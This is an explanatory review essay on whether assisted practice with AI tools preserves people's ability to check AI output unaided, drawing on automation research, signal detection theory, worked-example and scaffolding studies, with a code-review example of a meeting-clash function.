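# Does practice with AI help leave people able to check AI output on their own?

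## What unaided checking is and how its loss would show

Unaided checking is judging whether work contains an error without help from an AI assistant. Programmers do it when they read each other's code, and doctors do it when they look over a scan. It has become a practical concern in the oversight of AI systems, where a person, the overseer, judges a system's output and stops or corrects the system when it is wrong. Overseers increasingly work with another AI tool that marks likely faults, explains the work or proposes a verdict. Doing or reviewing tasks with such an aid is assisted practice. Psychologists studied how assisted practice affects people's later performance without the aid long before chatbots existed, and researchers have recently begun running similar experiments with AI tools.

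*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) describes an organization that uses AI to help maintain an important software service. Its staff review the changes, but an automated analysis service does much of the detailed checking. Reviewing gets faster, and fewer changes require anyone to work out a fault from scratch. Then the analysis service goes down, or the software changes so that the service can no longer validly check part of the work. The written policy is that experienced staff will review the changes instead, but nobody has established that they still can.

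During an outage, one of those reviewers knows she is checking without help. When the checker is running but passes a faulty change, she has to find the fault even though the checker has approved the change, and she has no particular reason to think there is anything to find. In both cases, the users' protection depends on what she can detect herself.

### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) raised this worry about chemical plants and flight decks, where machines ran normal operations and people stood by for abnormal ones. Designers automate a task because they think the human operator is unreliable, but they still rely on that operator to take over when the automation fails. Taking over requires practiced skill, and operators lose that practice when the automation does the task for them.

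Her example is an operator moving a plant to a new output level. An experienced operator makes few adjustments and the output moves smoothly to its target, while a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an operator who has spent a long time watching a machine may in effect have become a novice again. This loss of skill matters more because people take over when something has already gone wrong, which is when they need more skill than usual.

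Bainbridge made a parallel argument about knowledge, which bears most directly on code review. People recall knowledge more readily when they use it often, and they develop knowledge of how a process behaves only by using it and getting feedback on whether it worked. She concluded that the automated systems of her day relied on operators who had once run the plant by hand, and that later generations would lack that experience. She also argued that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person, may need the largest investment in training people.

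Bainbridge used studies of plant operators and general findings about memory to argue where to expect a loss, but did not measure how fast or how far checking ability fades. Code reviewers with an AI checker are also less idle than operators watching dials. They still read the code, see what the tool has flagged and may well learn something from it. If reading along with a capable tool counts as practice, Bainbridge's argument could fail for AI review. Finding out requires a way to separate what people can do with help from what they can still do without it.

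### Performance with help and learning that lasts

Psychologists draw that distinction with the terms "performance" and "learning." *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) defines performance as the temporary ups and downs in behavior or knowledge that an instructor can observe during practice or just after it. Learning is the relatively permanent change that supports long-term retention and transfer (using what one has learned in a different task or setting).

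Short-term performance and long-term learning can move in opposite directions. In a 1968 experiment that Soderstrom and Bjork review, people practiced following a target with a joystick, some while another person physically guided their movements. The guided group did better during training and on tests soon afterward. Six weeks later, the unguided group was ahead, and the guided group did no better than people who had only watched. The same reversal occurs in reading. People who read a passage twice recalled more of it after five minutes than people who read it once and then tried to recall it without feedback. After two days and after a week, the people who had tested themselves remembered more.

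In one experiment in the review, which comes close to Bainbridge's own setting, participants learned to troubleshoot a computer simulation of a chemical plant. Those who practiced on highly varied problems made more errors during practice but solved more new problems on a later test.

Learning can also build up while performance stays flat. Rats that wandered a maze for ten days without a reward showed few signs of having learned it. Once food appeared, their errors immediately dropped to about the level of rats that had been rewarded all along. So whether a reviewer's assisted scores rise or stay flat, they may not show how much she is learning. Her own impression is a poor guide too. In one survey in the same review, 93 percent of students judged cramming more effective than spacing their study out, although hundreds of experiments had shown the opposite.

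Most of this work used movements, word lists and short texts, and the help was physical guidance or a second reading. It does not predict that AI assistance will harm anyone's checking. But studies of AI assistance should follow the same rule of measurement and test people later, without the help.

Researchers on AI in education have often ignored that rule. In *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025) point to a meta-analysis of 69 studies that aimed to measure the effect of ChatGPT and similar tools on "student learning". Its main result was a gain of 0.7 standard deviations in academic performance, which Yan and colleagues think probably reflects success on the task at hand. They also cite a study of a task similar to reviewing, in which undergraduates gave better feedback on each other's work with AI help, but the improvement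 shrank when they no longer had the AI.

*Partners in Cognition* (Salomon, Perkins and Globerson, 1991) applies the same idea to tools. It separates effects *with* a technology, which occur while a person works with it, from effects *of* a technology, which show up later when the person works without it. The extra faults that the reviewer finds with her checker are an effect *with* it, and any change in what she finds alone the following month is an effect *of* it. Salomon and colleagues argue that both kinds of effect depend on how mindfully the person engages with the tool.

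Using a tool can leave people better at working without it. Riva, La Rocca and colleagues (2026) report in *When AI performs, what remains?*, a review of this literature, that an AI assistant raised the number of issues that 5,172 customer-support agents resolved per hour by 15 percent on average. During outages of the system, the agents kept part of that gain. The finding comes from a single firm and concerns answering customers rather than finding errors, but it shows that help does not always leave people weaker.

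A more radical reply to this worry is that the person alone is the wrong thing to test. Perkins (1993), in *Person-plus*, contrasts the "person-solo" with the "person-plus", the person together with notes, instruments and colleagues. An engineer designing a bridge relies on tables of material strengths and on design software, and nobody learns much about the bridge by taking them away. On this view, the combined system must be able to get at the knowledge it needs, but in principle it doesn't matter whether that knowledge is inside or outside the person's head. This seems right for a great deal of work, and few people mind that calculators have weakened long division. It is much less persuasive for an overseer, whose job includes the days when the tool is down or wrong. By Perkins's own criterion, the system cannot get at knowledge held in a checker that has failed. Perkins also grants that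 some concern with the person alone is justified.

### Why a person misses an error

Suppose that during the outage our reviewer approves a change that lets ordinary users read other people's records. Several quite different histories could explain this mistake.

Someone who can't spot a fault in AI output may never have learned how. Medical educators call this "never-skilling", which the UW School of Medicine and Public Health's *Questions on AI in education* (2026) explains as failing to develop abilities in the first place. Anthropic, the AI developer, ran a randomized trial in which 52 mostly junior software engineers used a programming library that was new to them, some with an AI assistant and some without. On a quiz minutes later, which everyone took without AI, the assisted group averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent. The gap was widest on questions about finding and diagnosing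 errors in code. The assisted group had missed a chance to acquire a skill rather than lost one, since they had not known the library before. Because the quiz came so soon, it does not show how large the gap would have been a month later.

A related problem is "mis-skilling", the same school's term for learning the wrong lessons from a flawed tool. A reviewer who has repeatedly seen a checker pass one pattern of code may come to believe the pattern is safe. The errors she misses would then cluster in code with that pattern.

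Or she may have had the skill once and lost it through lack of use. This is deskilling in the strict sense, which Bainbridge predicted for plant operators.

The remaining possibility is that she could have found the fault and didn't. She may have been tired, or skimming because the checker usually handles this sort of thing. If the checker was running, she may have accepted its answer without examining the evidence, which is deference. Gan and Gan add the case of an expert who has not kept up with the current situation. Bainbridge noticed the same thing in control rooms, where manual operators would arrive a quarter to half an hour before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing. A reviewer who has not followed the last month of changes still has her skill but lacks the information she needs to apply it.

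These histories call for different remedies. Someone who never learned needs teaching, and someone whose skill has faded needs regular practice. Someone who is deferring or coasting needs her work arranged differently, for instance so that she records her own judgment before she sees the tool's.

Losing a skill and not using it also leave different evidence, although a single test score cannot separate them. To show deskilling, researchers need proof that the person could once do the task. To show that a skill is intact but unused, they need to see it return when the person has a reason to try or cannot see the tool's verdict. Riva and colleagues describe experiments in which people who lost an AI assistant after about ten minutes solved fewer short arithmetic and reading problems, and gave up more often, than people who had never had one. People are unlikely to forget arithmetic in ten minutes,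 so Riva and colleagues caution that a drop straight after withdrawal may reflect motivation or adjustment to the changed conditions. Longer periods do not remove this uncertainty. When doctors' unaided detection of growths in the colon fell after their clinics introduced AI, a loss of skill, a change in effort, or both could have contributed.

### Separating ability from readiness to flag

Even a drop in the number of errors a reviewer catches is ambiguous. Suppose the organization tests her on 200 unfamiliar code changes before it introduces the checker. Half contain a planted fault and half are sound. She flags 80 of the 100 faulty changes and 20 of the 100 sound ones, so her hit rate (the share of real errors she flags) is 80 percent and her false-alarm rate (the share of correct items she wrongly flags) is 20 percent. A year later, on a comparable test with the checker off, her hit rate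 is 65 percent and her false-alarm rate is 10 percent.

The reviewer now flags less of everything, good and bad. That alone would lower her hits, so a manager who looks only at hits will conclude that she has got worse. Signal detection theory, the standard way of analyzing such judgments, separates her ability to spot faults from her readiness to flag. It assumes that every change arouses some degree of suspicion and that she flags those above a certain threshold. Faulty changes arouse more suspicion on average, but the distributions for faulty and sound changes overlap. The distance between the centers of the two distributions is her sensitivity, written d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), which measures how well she tells faulty changes from sound ones. The position of the threshold is her readiness to flag.

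The formula is short:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. Fifty percent becomes 0, 80 percent becomes 0.84 and 20 percent becomes −0.84. Her d′ was 0.84 + 0.84, or 1.68, on the earlier test and 0.39 + 1.28, or 1.67, on the later one. Her ability to tell good code from bad barely changed, but her threshold rose by a little under half a standard deviation.

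A real loss of ability would have lowered d′. For example, if her hits had fallen to 65 percent while her false alarms stayed at 20 percent, d′ would have dropped to 1.23.

| Test result | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the checker | 80% | 20% | 1.68 |
| A year later, if she has become less ready to flag | 65% | 10% | 1.67 |
| A year later, if she has become less able | 65% | 20% | 1.23 |

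The rise in her threshold still matters to the software's users, since 15 more faults in every hundred now get past her, but it is easier to fix. The organization can ask her to flag more and accept the extra false alarms. Gan and Gan simulate an organization whose staff have had little recent practice. When the checker first fails, its reviewers catch 21.5 percent of errors at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. If the organization tolerates false alarms on 20 percent of sound items, the same reviewers catch 50.6 percent, with no added skill. A high hit rate alone therefore doesn't show skill, since a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. This is why Gan and Gan want testers to count false alarms every time.

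Overall accuracy is no more reliable as a measure, because faulty changes are rarer in everyday work than on a test. The reviewer went from catching 80 percent of faulty changes and wrongly flagging 20 percent of sound ones to catching 65 percent and wrongly flagging 10 percent. If one change in ten is faulty, the share of changes she judges correctly rises from 80 to 87.5 percent, even though more bugs reach users.

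The formula for d′ assumes that suspicion varies as much across faulty items as across sound ones, and where that fails, analysts need a different index. Estimates of d′ are also noisy. Gan and Gan calculate a standard error of about 0.25 for 100 faulty and 100 sound cases in one simulated setting. With errors of that size, a single reviewer's drop from 1.68 to 1.23 would be hard to tell from chance, so researchers have to pool results from many people or use many more cases.

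More importantly for the question of lost skill, d′ reflects the ability a person uses, which may be less than the ability she has. A reviewer's d′ will fall if she has forgotten how to check, but also if she skims or goes along with a mistaken verdict on the screen. Signal detection can show when a reviewer has only become more reluctant to flag errors, but showing that a fall in d′ means lost skill also requires evidence about effort and deference.

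### What practice leaves and what the tool adds

The remaining problem is connecting a change in someone's checking to their earlier practice. Trattner (2026) proposes two quantities for this in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*. The paper is about people judging whether factual claims are true, but the definitions apply just as well to code.

The Epistemic Transfer Effect (ETE) is the difference in later unaided performance between people who practiced one way and people who practiced another. In slightly simplified symbols:

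ETE(c, k) = E[Y(c) − Y(k)]

Here c is the kind of practice under study, such as reviewing with an AI checker, and k is the practice it is compared with. Y(c) is 1 if a person who practiced under c judges a new item correctly on a later test without the AI tool, and 0 if not. Y(k) is the same for practice under k, and E is the average over people and items. The items have to be new, or the test might only measure memory of old answers. The delay has to be long enough for short-lived effects to wear off, and both groups must have the same other resources, such as documentation or a search engine. The choice of items, delay and resources is part of the definition, so an ETE after one week is a different quantity from an ETE after a year. Each person's result can be observed under only one kind of practice, so researchers estimate the effect by randomly assigning people to one or the other.

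Tool-Removal Cost (TRC) concerns the present. It is the difference between how well people perform now with the tool and how well they perform now without it, after the same practice:

TRC(c) = E[P(c, 1) − P(c, 0)]

P is accuracy on a short test soon after practice, with 1 meaning that the tool is available and 0 that it is not.

Trattner stresses that a large removal cost does not prove damage, although the name suggests it. Suppose the reviewer judges 70 percent of changes correctly alone and 80 percent with the checker, a removal cost of 10 points. The vendor then improves the checker, and with it she reaches 90 percent. The removal cost has doubled to 20 points, but she still judges 70 percent correctly alone. Removal cost rises whenever the tool gets better, so we should expect today's AI tools to produce large ones. It can also be negative, when a bad tool makes people perform worse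 than they do alone.

In a study of health claims that Trattner reports, participants who had practiced with an assistant that gave its answer first judged 88.6 percent of claims correctly with its help and 69.2 percent without it. This 19-point gap is easy to misread as dependence. The assistant's answers were always correct, which raises the assisted score whatever has happened to the user. Participants also judged the assisted claims before the unassisted ones, so fatigue could account for some of the difference. Trattner therefore does not treat the gap as a proper estimate of the effect of removing the assistant, let alone as evidence of lost skill.

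The transfer effect is the better guide to what people retain from practice, but its size depends entirely on the comparison group. In Trattner's hypothetical example, people who practiced with AI later score 70 percent alone, people who practiced the same task without AI also score 70, and people who had no extra practice score 60. The removal cost is 20 points. The transfer effect is zero when the comparison is practice without AI and plus 10 points when it is no extra practice. If a study compared AI practice only with practice without AI, a careless reader might conclude that AI practice taught people nothing, although they had gained as much as they would have by working unaided. Trattner's proposed trial protocol includes both comparison groups for this reason.

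Zero in that example means that the two kinds of practice have been shown to be equally good. Failing to find a difference doesn't show this, since the study may have been too small to detect one. Researchers who want to claim equivalence have to state in advance the largest difference they would ignore, then show that the plausible range of the effect lies within that limit.

Neither comparison measures deskilling, which is a decline from what a person could do before. If a group of trainees starts at 60 percent, and after a month those who practiced with AI score 65 while those who practiced alone score 72, the transfer effect is minus 7 points. This might well be reported as AI eroding their skills, although both groups improved and the AI users only learned less than they could have. The transfer effect can also hide a decline. If experts start at 85 and score 78 after a year of assisted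 reviewing, while their colleagues score 79 after a year of unassisted reviewing, the effect is only minus 1, but both groups have gotten worse, perhaps because the code base changed. To find out whether AI reduced the experts' skill, a researcher needs their scores from before the tool arrived, on test items of equal difficulty, and a comparison group that kept working without it.

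## What people learn from studying finished solutions

Research on teaching has found that beginners often learn more from studying finished solutions than from spending the same time solving problems themselves. An overseer who reviews an AI system's answer is also reading a finished solution, so she may learn no less from it than from solving the problem herself.

The finished solutions in this research are worked examples, which show a learner a problem and the steps that solve it. *Learning from Examples*, a review of the research by Atkinson, Derry and colleagues (2000), includes one about a box of three red balls and two white ones. The problem is to find the probability of drawing a red ball and then a white one, without putting the first ball back. In the solution, the chance of drawing red first is 3/5. Four balls then remain, two of them white, so the chance of drawing white is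 2/4, and multiplying the two gives 3/10. A chatbot would answer the same question in much the same way.

### Why reading a solution can teach more than finding one

The usual explanation is based on working memory, which lets people hold and combine only a few things at a time. For example, a student new to algebra might have to solve (a + b)/c = d for a. She doesn't recognize the type of equation, so she has to search for a solution. She compares the equation with the form she wants, picks an operation that might bring it closer, works out the result and decides whether it helped. She also has to remember what she has already tried. She may well arrive at a = cd − b and still learn little, because the search took up the attention she needed to notice which operation to use for which feature of the equation.

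If she reads a solution instead, she sees the writer multiply both sides by c and then subtract b. She doesn't have to search for the steps, so she can use her working memory to connect the form of the equation with their order. Over several examples she builds a schema, a memory structure that lets her recognize a type of problem and recall how to solve it. Psychologists call the demand a task makes on working memory its cognitive load, and this explanation became part of cognitive load theory.

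Sweller and Cooper tested the idea in 1985 with five experiments on algebra. In the first, which compared Year 9, Year 11 and university students, the more experienced students were better at remembering equations and at telling apart equations that looked alike but needed different solutions. They used the other four to test whether worked examples would help students acquire this kind of knowledge. According to Matuschak's notes on the study, *The Use of Worked Examples as a Substitute for Problem Solving*, students in the last experiment who had studied examples solved similar test problems in about half the time and made a fifth as many errors, with study time held equal.

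The gain did not extend to test problems with a different structure. Sweller and Cooper concluded that beginners hold general algebra rules in only a limited number of schemas, and that they may need a lot of practice on varied problems to move beyond these. What someone learns from one solution may therefore be little help when she later checks unfamiliar work, unless that work is very similar.

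If worked examples help by freeing working memory, a badly designed example should lose its advantage. Atkinson and colleagues describe a 1988 study in which Tarmizi and Sweller gave students geometry examples with the diagram in one place and the explanation in another, so the students had to keep matching the two. They did no better than students who had practiced by solving problems, and they took longer on the later test. When Tarmizi and Sweller wrote the explanation into the diagram, the advantage returned. An AI tool that changes code in one window and explains the change in another may well have the same drawback.

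*A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues, 2023) combined 55 studies of students from elementary school to college. On average, worked examples raised mathematics performance by 0.48 standard deviations, a moderate benefit. If scores follow a bell curve, a student in the middle of the worked-example group would outscore about 68 percent of the comparison group.

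That figure reflects studying examples combined with solving problems, not reading alone. According to The Learning Scientists' *Worked Examples*, one group in the typical experiment alternates between studying examples and solving problems, while the other only solves problems.

Critics have also objected that worked examples look good only in comparison with unsupported problem solving. *The worked-example effect* reports two experiments that partly answer this objection. One group solved problems with a computer tutor that supported them as they worked, and the other used a version of the tutor in which worked examples gradually gave way to problems. In the first experiment, both groups gained about the same skill and understanding, but the example group needed less time. In the second, the example group again needed less time and also gained a deeper conceptual understanding.

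### Explaining the steps

Even a correct solution leaves out many of the reasons for its steps. In one textbook physics example, a block hangs from three strings that meet in a knot, and the solution treats the knot as "the body" without explaining why. It does so because the three forces meet at the knot and the knot is at rest, so the forces on it must add up to zero. A student who misses this can follow every line and still not know where to start on the next problem.

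In *Self-Explanations*, Chi, Bassok and colleagues (1989) studied how students fill such gaps. Eight students with no college physics worked through chapters of the textbook in a laboratory, then studied three worked examples while thinking aloud. Afterward they solved 12 problems modeled on the examples and 7 harder ones from the end of the chapter. The researchers then compared what the four better solvers and the four poorer solvers had said while studying.

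| | Better solvers | Poorer solvers |
|---|---|---|
| Score on all problems | 82% | 46% |
| Score on the harder chapter problems | 68% | 30% |
| Minutes spent on each example | 13 | 7.4 |
| Explanations of the physics, per example | 15.9 | 4.3 |

The explanations also differed in content. Nearly all of the better solvers' explanations gave a condition, a consequence or a purpose for a step, whereas about a third of the poorer solvers' explanations only put the diagram into words. The two groups had stated Newton's laws equally well before they saw the examples, so the better solvers did not simply start out knowing the laws better.

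A comparison of eight students sorted after the fact cannot show that explaining caused the better scores, because abler students may both explain more and score higher. Training experiments give stronger evidence. In one that Atkinson and colleagues review, Renkl and others gave half of their learners about 15 minutes of training in explaining steps to themselves, while the rest practiced thinking aloud. Everyone then studied examples about compound interest. The trained learners explained far more and did better on problems that required them to adapt what they had learned.

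Simply prompting people to explain has a weaker record. Barbieri and colleagues found that worked examples helped less when they came with self-explanation prompts. Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023) lists results from an earlier meta-analysis by Bisra and others, in which prompts raised learning by 0.79 standard deviations for people studying text, 0.48 for people solving problems, and 0.36 for people studying worked examples. Unlike the other two results, the last is not marked as statistically significant. A prompt does not guarantee a good explanation, so neither the Barbieri nor the Bisra finding shows that explaining is useless. Some examples also offer little to explain. Nathan and others, also in Atkinson and colleagues' review, found that training in self-explanation helped students with algebra story problems but not with the mechanical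 rearrangement of equations.

Without training, most people explain little to themselves as they study a solution. Renkl found that most learners in one of his studies read examples passively or superficially. Some of the successful minority worked out the principle behind each group of steps. Others predicted the next step before looking at it and then compared the two, much as a reviewer might write down her own verdict before reading the AI tool's.

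### When the reader already knows the subject

Many overseers are experienced in the work they review, so worked examples may not help them, or may even hinder them. Kalyuga and colleagues described this pattern in 2003 as the expertise reversal effect. *The Expertise Reversal Effect (2003)*, a summary of their paper, again attributes it to working memory. Someone who already has a schema for the task doesn't need the guidance, but she still has to read it and fit it to what she knows, which uses attention she could have given to the problem.

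A 2025 meta-analysis of the effect by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod covered 60 studies, 176 measured effects and almost 6,000 participants. According to Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, learners with little prior knowledge gained 0.505 standard deviations more from teaching with a lot of support than from teaching with little, while learners with a lot of prior knowledge gained 0.428 standard deviations less. The reversal was strongest in higher education, the setting closest to professional training. *Effects of Worked Example on Students' Learning Outcomes in Complex Algebraic Problems* reports a full reversal with worked examples among high-ability students.

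It is less clear what this means for a reviewer with twenty years of experience. "Expertise" in this research is specific to a task and does not mean high-level professional skill, according to the Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications*. A student who has already covered a topic can count as an expert, and a senior engineer can count as a novice with a programming library she has never used. She might learn a lot from AI-written code for that library but very little from AI-written code of a kind she has produced for years.

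The negative figure also compares two ways of teaching, so it is not evidence of deskilling, but it does weaken the hope that reading good AI output is as useful to experienced people as practice. Atkinson and colleagues give a related reason for doubt, based on a theory of skill. In that theory, examples matter most early on, when people solve new problems by comparing them with familiar ones, but people have to solve problems themselves to become fast and automatic.

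### How an AI answer differs from a worked example

Worked examples teach well partly because of what a teacher does with them. An AI tool can give a beginner as many solutions to study as they want, but at work those solutions usually come without any of that teaching.

A teacher normally makes sure that a worked example is correct, so the student can put all her effort into understanding it. An overseer can't assume that an answer is right, because her job is to find out. She may learn a mistake if she studies a wrong answer as if it were correct, but if she tests every step, she has to do much of the mental work that a worked example would have spared her. Some teachers use faulty examples on purpose, though Barbieri and colleagues found larger benefits from correct ones.

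Teachers also choose examples so that students can see what the problems have in common. In an experiment that Atkinson and colleagues describe, Quilici and Mayer taught students about three statistical tests. Some students saw each test with several kinds of story, and the same kinds for all three tests. Others saw each test with only one kind of story. Only the first group became better than untaught students at sorting new problems by the test they required. The others had no way of knowing that the story didn't matter. But AI answers at work come in whatever order the tasks do. A reviewer might see forty similar changes to the same product and never find out which of their shared features are essential.

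Trafton and Reiser, whose study is in the same review, tested whether it matters when people practice what an example shows. They gave each of two groups six programming examples and six practice problems. One group solved a matching problem straight after each example, while the other studied all six examples before solving the problems. The group that alternated was faster and more accurate on the final test. Someone using AI at work tends to go straight on to the next task with the tool still running, so they may never have to solve a problem alone.

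Unlike a textbook, an AI tool can explain any step on request, but it is uncertain whether people learn much from explanations they did not produce. Preliminary results in LearnLab's *Hausmann Study* suggest that ready-made explanations teach less than explanations students work out themselves. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) cites three experiments by Gajos and Mamykina in which people judged the nutrients in meals. People learned from an AI system's explanations when it gave no recommendation. When they saw a recommendation and explanation together, they learned no more than from being told whether they were right, even though they had made their own decision first.

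Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, argues that an AI system's explanation of its answer may not reflect how the system reached that answer. A doctor who reads the explanation has to check both the explanation and the answer.

A programmer could instead ask the AI for two solutions to the same kind of problem in different settings, explain the steps to herself, and then write a third solution without the AI. That would be much closer to the practice that worked well in these experiments, but a busy reviewer may not have time for it.

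### One function read two ways

Suppose an AI tool writes this function to report whether two meetings clash:

```
def clash(a, b):
    return a.start < b.end and b.start < a.end
```

One reviewer is checking a correct function that detects whether two meetings clash. She tries it on two meetings that clash and two that don't, sees the right answers and approves it. She now remembers roughly what such a function looks like.

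Another reviewer asks why two comparisons are enough. Two meetings avoid a clash only if the first ends by the time the second starts, or the second ends by the time the first starts. The function checks that neither is the case. She also asks why it uses "less than" rather than "less than or equal to". It does so because a meeting ending at ten doesn't clash with one starting at ten.

Some months later, both review a staff leave program, this time without AI. It contains the same line of code, but leave covers whole days. A request for March 3 to 5 and another for March 5 to 7 both include March 5, yet the function reports no clash. The first reviewer has approved this line before and will probably approve it again. The second knows which assumption about end times the "less than" sign depends on, so she can notice that it no longer holds.

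In a different program, a colleague has written the meeting test as `not (a.end <= b.start or b.end <= a.start)`, which gives the same results as the original. The second reviewer can work that out from her two cases, but the first may flag the code because it looks unfamiliar. The first reviewer therefore risks both misses and false alarms, which means lower sensitivity and not just a different readiness to flag.

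Trattner describes this difference as storing an answer versus learning a rule, and proposes a kind of question that requires the rule. A reviewer who is asked which change to the booking rules would make the function wrong has to work out what the code depends on. She can't copy the answer from the AI tool's verdict, as she could if asked whether the function is correct. Trattner theorizes that people learn to judge mainly through checks like this, and that reading a correct explanation without making the check adds little. Trattner has explored the theory only in simulations so far, and accepts that the assumption about reading is least plausible for novices, who learn well from worked examples.

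## What withdrawing support gradually does

After showing learners finished solutions, teachers usually hand over the work a little at a time, and many researchers think help should always work this way. The evidence is mixed. Gradual withdrawal did well in several small experiments, but learners also gained a good deal from help that nobody withdrew. If the researchers are right, people who practice with an AI tool that is always on may struggle without it.

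### Where the idea came from

Wood, Bruner and Ross introduced the metaphor of scaffolding in a 1976 paper about an adult tutor helping young children build a pyramid out of wooden blocks. The tutor handled what the child could not yet do, so that the child could concentrate on the rest. This could mean demonstrating a move, pointing out a feature the child had overlooked, or keeping a frustrated child interested. The tutor gave more help when the child struggled and less when the child was managing, and the child still did most of the building.

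A scaffold is temporary support that lets a learner do a task they could not yet do alone. Fading means gradually removing that support as the learner improves. Course material from Alison, an online-learning company, compares scaffolding to the wooden frame that holds up a brick arch until the arch is finished and can stand by itself.

Theorists thought fading, the gradual withdrawal of support, was essential to scaffolding because learners never have to take over if the help is permanent. By this definition, a calculator is not a scaffold, since people expect to keep using it, and neither is an AI checker that a company leaves running indefinitely.

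They also held that learners must be able to recognize a good result before they can work alone. A child who can't tell a proper pyramid from a botched one doesn't know when to stop. A code reviewer's whole task is to tell sound work from botched work, so a checker that displays a verdict does the part a tutor would try to leave to her.

The 1976 paper is weak support for any of this. Hendrick, in *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding*, points out that it was descriptive, and that educators later merged its ideas with psychologist Lev Vygotsky's theory about the gap between what children can do alone and what they can do with help. To find out whether withdrawing support gradually matters, researchers need experiments that compare it with something else.

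### Removing one step at a time

*From Studying Examples to Solving Problems* (Renkl, Atkinson and Maier, 2000) reports two such experiments with worked examples. Earlier researchers had usually alternated a complete example with a complete problem, so a student went from doing none of the steps to doing all of them. Renkl, Atkinson and Maier instead removed the worked steps from the examples one by one.

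One of their exercises asks what a factory pays per month to run a melting furnace day and night at 1,000 volts and 20 amperes, if a kilowatt-hour costs 0.22 German marks. The student can multiply volts by amperes to get the power, 20 kilowatts. Over a 30-day month of 720 hours, the furnace uses 14,400 kilowatt-hours, which cost 3,168 marks. With four exercises of this kind, the fading sequence looks like this:

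| Exercise | Power | Energy used | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shown | Shown | Shown |
| 2 | Shown | Shown | Student works it out |
| 3 | Shown | Student works it out | Student works it out |
| 4 | Student works it out | Student works it out | Student works it out |

The first experiment took place in two ninth-grade classes in the lowest track of the German school system. Twenty students followed the fading sequence for one 45-minute lesson. Fifteen others got an example and a problem, then another of each. Students in both classes worked out six of the twelve steps themselves and saw the full solution after each exercise, so they had the same amount of practice in a different order.

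Two days later the students took a test. The near-transfer problems used the same method with a new story and new numbers, and the fading class scored 79 percent on them, compared with 62 percent for the other class. The far-transfer problems required a different method, such as working back from a refrigerator's yearly cost to its power. The fading class scored 36 percent on these and the other class 21 percent, but with such small groups the difference was not statistically significant. The students were not randomly assigned to the classes, and one of the researchers taught both classes and knew which result the team expected.

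The second experiment fixed these weaknesses. The researchers randomly assigned 54 psychology students to groups, and a computer program taught them probability. This time, the program removed the first step first. Fading again improved near transfer. The students in the fading group also made fewer errors while practicing, which statistically accounted for at least part of their advantage.

That explanation is hard to reconcile with the chemical-plant simulation described earlier, where people who made more errors in practice later solved more new problems. People may learn little from errors caused by an abrupt jump in difficulty, but learn to handle unfamiliar faults from errors made while meeting many kinds of fault. An overseer needs to handle unfamiliar faults at least as much as familiar ones, and the fading experiments give clear evidence only for problems that resemble the practice.

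Leaving gaps in worked solutions may also help, even when support isn't withdrawn gradually. Renkl, Atkinson and Maier describe an experiment in which Stark replaced parts of worked solutions with question marks. Learners tried to supply each missing step and then saw the correct one. They explained the solutions to themselves better and applied the methods to new problems better than learners who studied complete solutions. An earlier study by Paas, however, found no such difference. In another experiment, people who tried a problem before seeing a matching example learned more than people who saw only examples, perhaps because they read the solution with a particular difficulty in mind.

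### Letting the learner's progress set the pace

A fixed sequence removes the same step from everyone at the same moment, which will be too early for some learners and too late for others because of the expertise reversal effect. In *Does learning from worked-out examples improve tutored problem solving?*, Renkl, Schwonke and colleagues instead used a computer tutor to time the removal for each student. The tutor was a geometry program that sets problems, gives feedback on each step and offers hints. Students had to enter an explanation for every step, even when the program had filled in the answer. In the adaptive version, the program stopped filling in answers once a student's own answers and explanations suggested that they understood the material.

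Tutors of this type judge understanding with a method called knowledge tracing. For each rule, the program keeps an estimate P of the probability that the student knows it. After a correct answer, it updates the estimate:

P(knows the rule, given a correct answer) = P(1 − s) / [P(1 − s) + (1 − P)g]

Here s is the chance that a student who knows the rule slips up, and g is the chance that a student who doesn't know it guesses right. Suppose P is 0.4, s is 0.1 and g is 0.2. One correct answer raises P to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12), or 0.75. The program then adds a little for the chance that the student learned the rule from the step itself. A wrong answer lowers P by the same kind of calculation.

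In a classroom experiment with 51 tenth-graders in Pennsylvania, students with adaptive fading scored 0.96 standard deviations higher on a delayed test than students who solved every problem with the tutor's ordinary help. That is a large difference, but each group had only about 17 students. In a laboratory experiment with 57 German students, the adaptive group did better on transfer than the ordinary-tutor and fixed-fading groups combined, right after practice and on a delayed test. In an experiment on electrical circuits, high school students retained and transferred more when the program gave them more steps to solve only after a correct attempt than when it faded support in a fixed sequence.

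Other studies in the geometry project were less encouraging. In a laboratory study of 45 students, fixed fading made no overall difference to how much students learned or how long they took, although students finished faster with it in both experiments in *The worked-example effect*. *Accounting for Beneficial Effects of Worked Examples in Tutored Problem Solving* (Salden, Koedinger and colleagues, 2010) suggests that examples may help partly by giving novices the information they need more quickly. If so, a student with a good tutor and no examples would often learn as much but take a little longer.

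### How much a tutor should tell

Students who use these tutors can also ask for help, and it is hard to know how much to give them. Koedinger and Aleven named this the assistance dilemma in 2007. A tutor that gives information straight away spares the student a fruitless search, but may also spare them the thinking that would have taught them something. If the tutor withholds the information, the student may do that thinking or may flounder. The right amount of help depends on what the student already knows and which part of the work the help replaces.

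Many tutoring programs compromise by giving hints in stages. Belland (2017), in *Instructional Scaffolding in STEM Education*, describes how students get a more detailed hint each time they press a hint button, until the program gives them the solution. Suppose a student needs to find the angle next to a 62-degree angle on a straight line. The first hint might point her to the line, the next might give the rule that angles along a straight line add up to 180 degrees, and the last might give her the answer to enter, 118.

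The ladder of hints depends on students being able to tell when they are struggling too much. Some find they can keep pressing the hint button until the answer appears. A student who does this can complete every step and learn nothing about angles. But if she stops to work out why the answer is 118, the last hint serves as a short worked example. The geometry project replaced the usual ladder with a worked example in classes with 104 students, and found no overall difference in learning or time spent.

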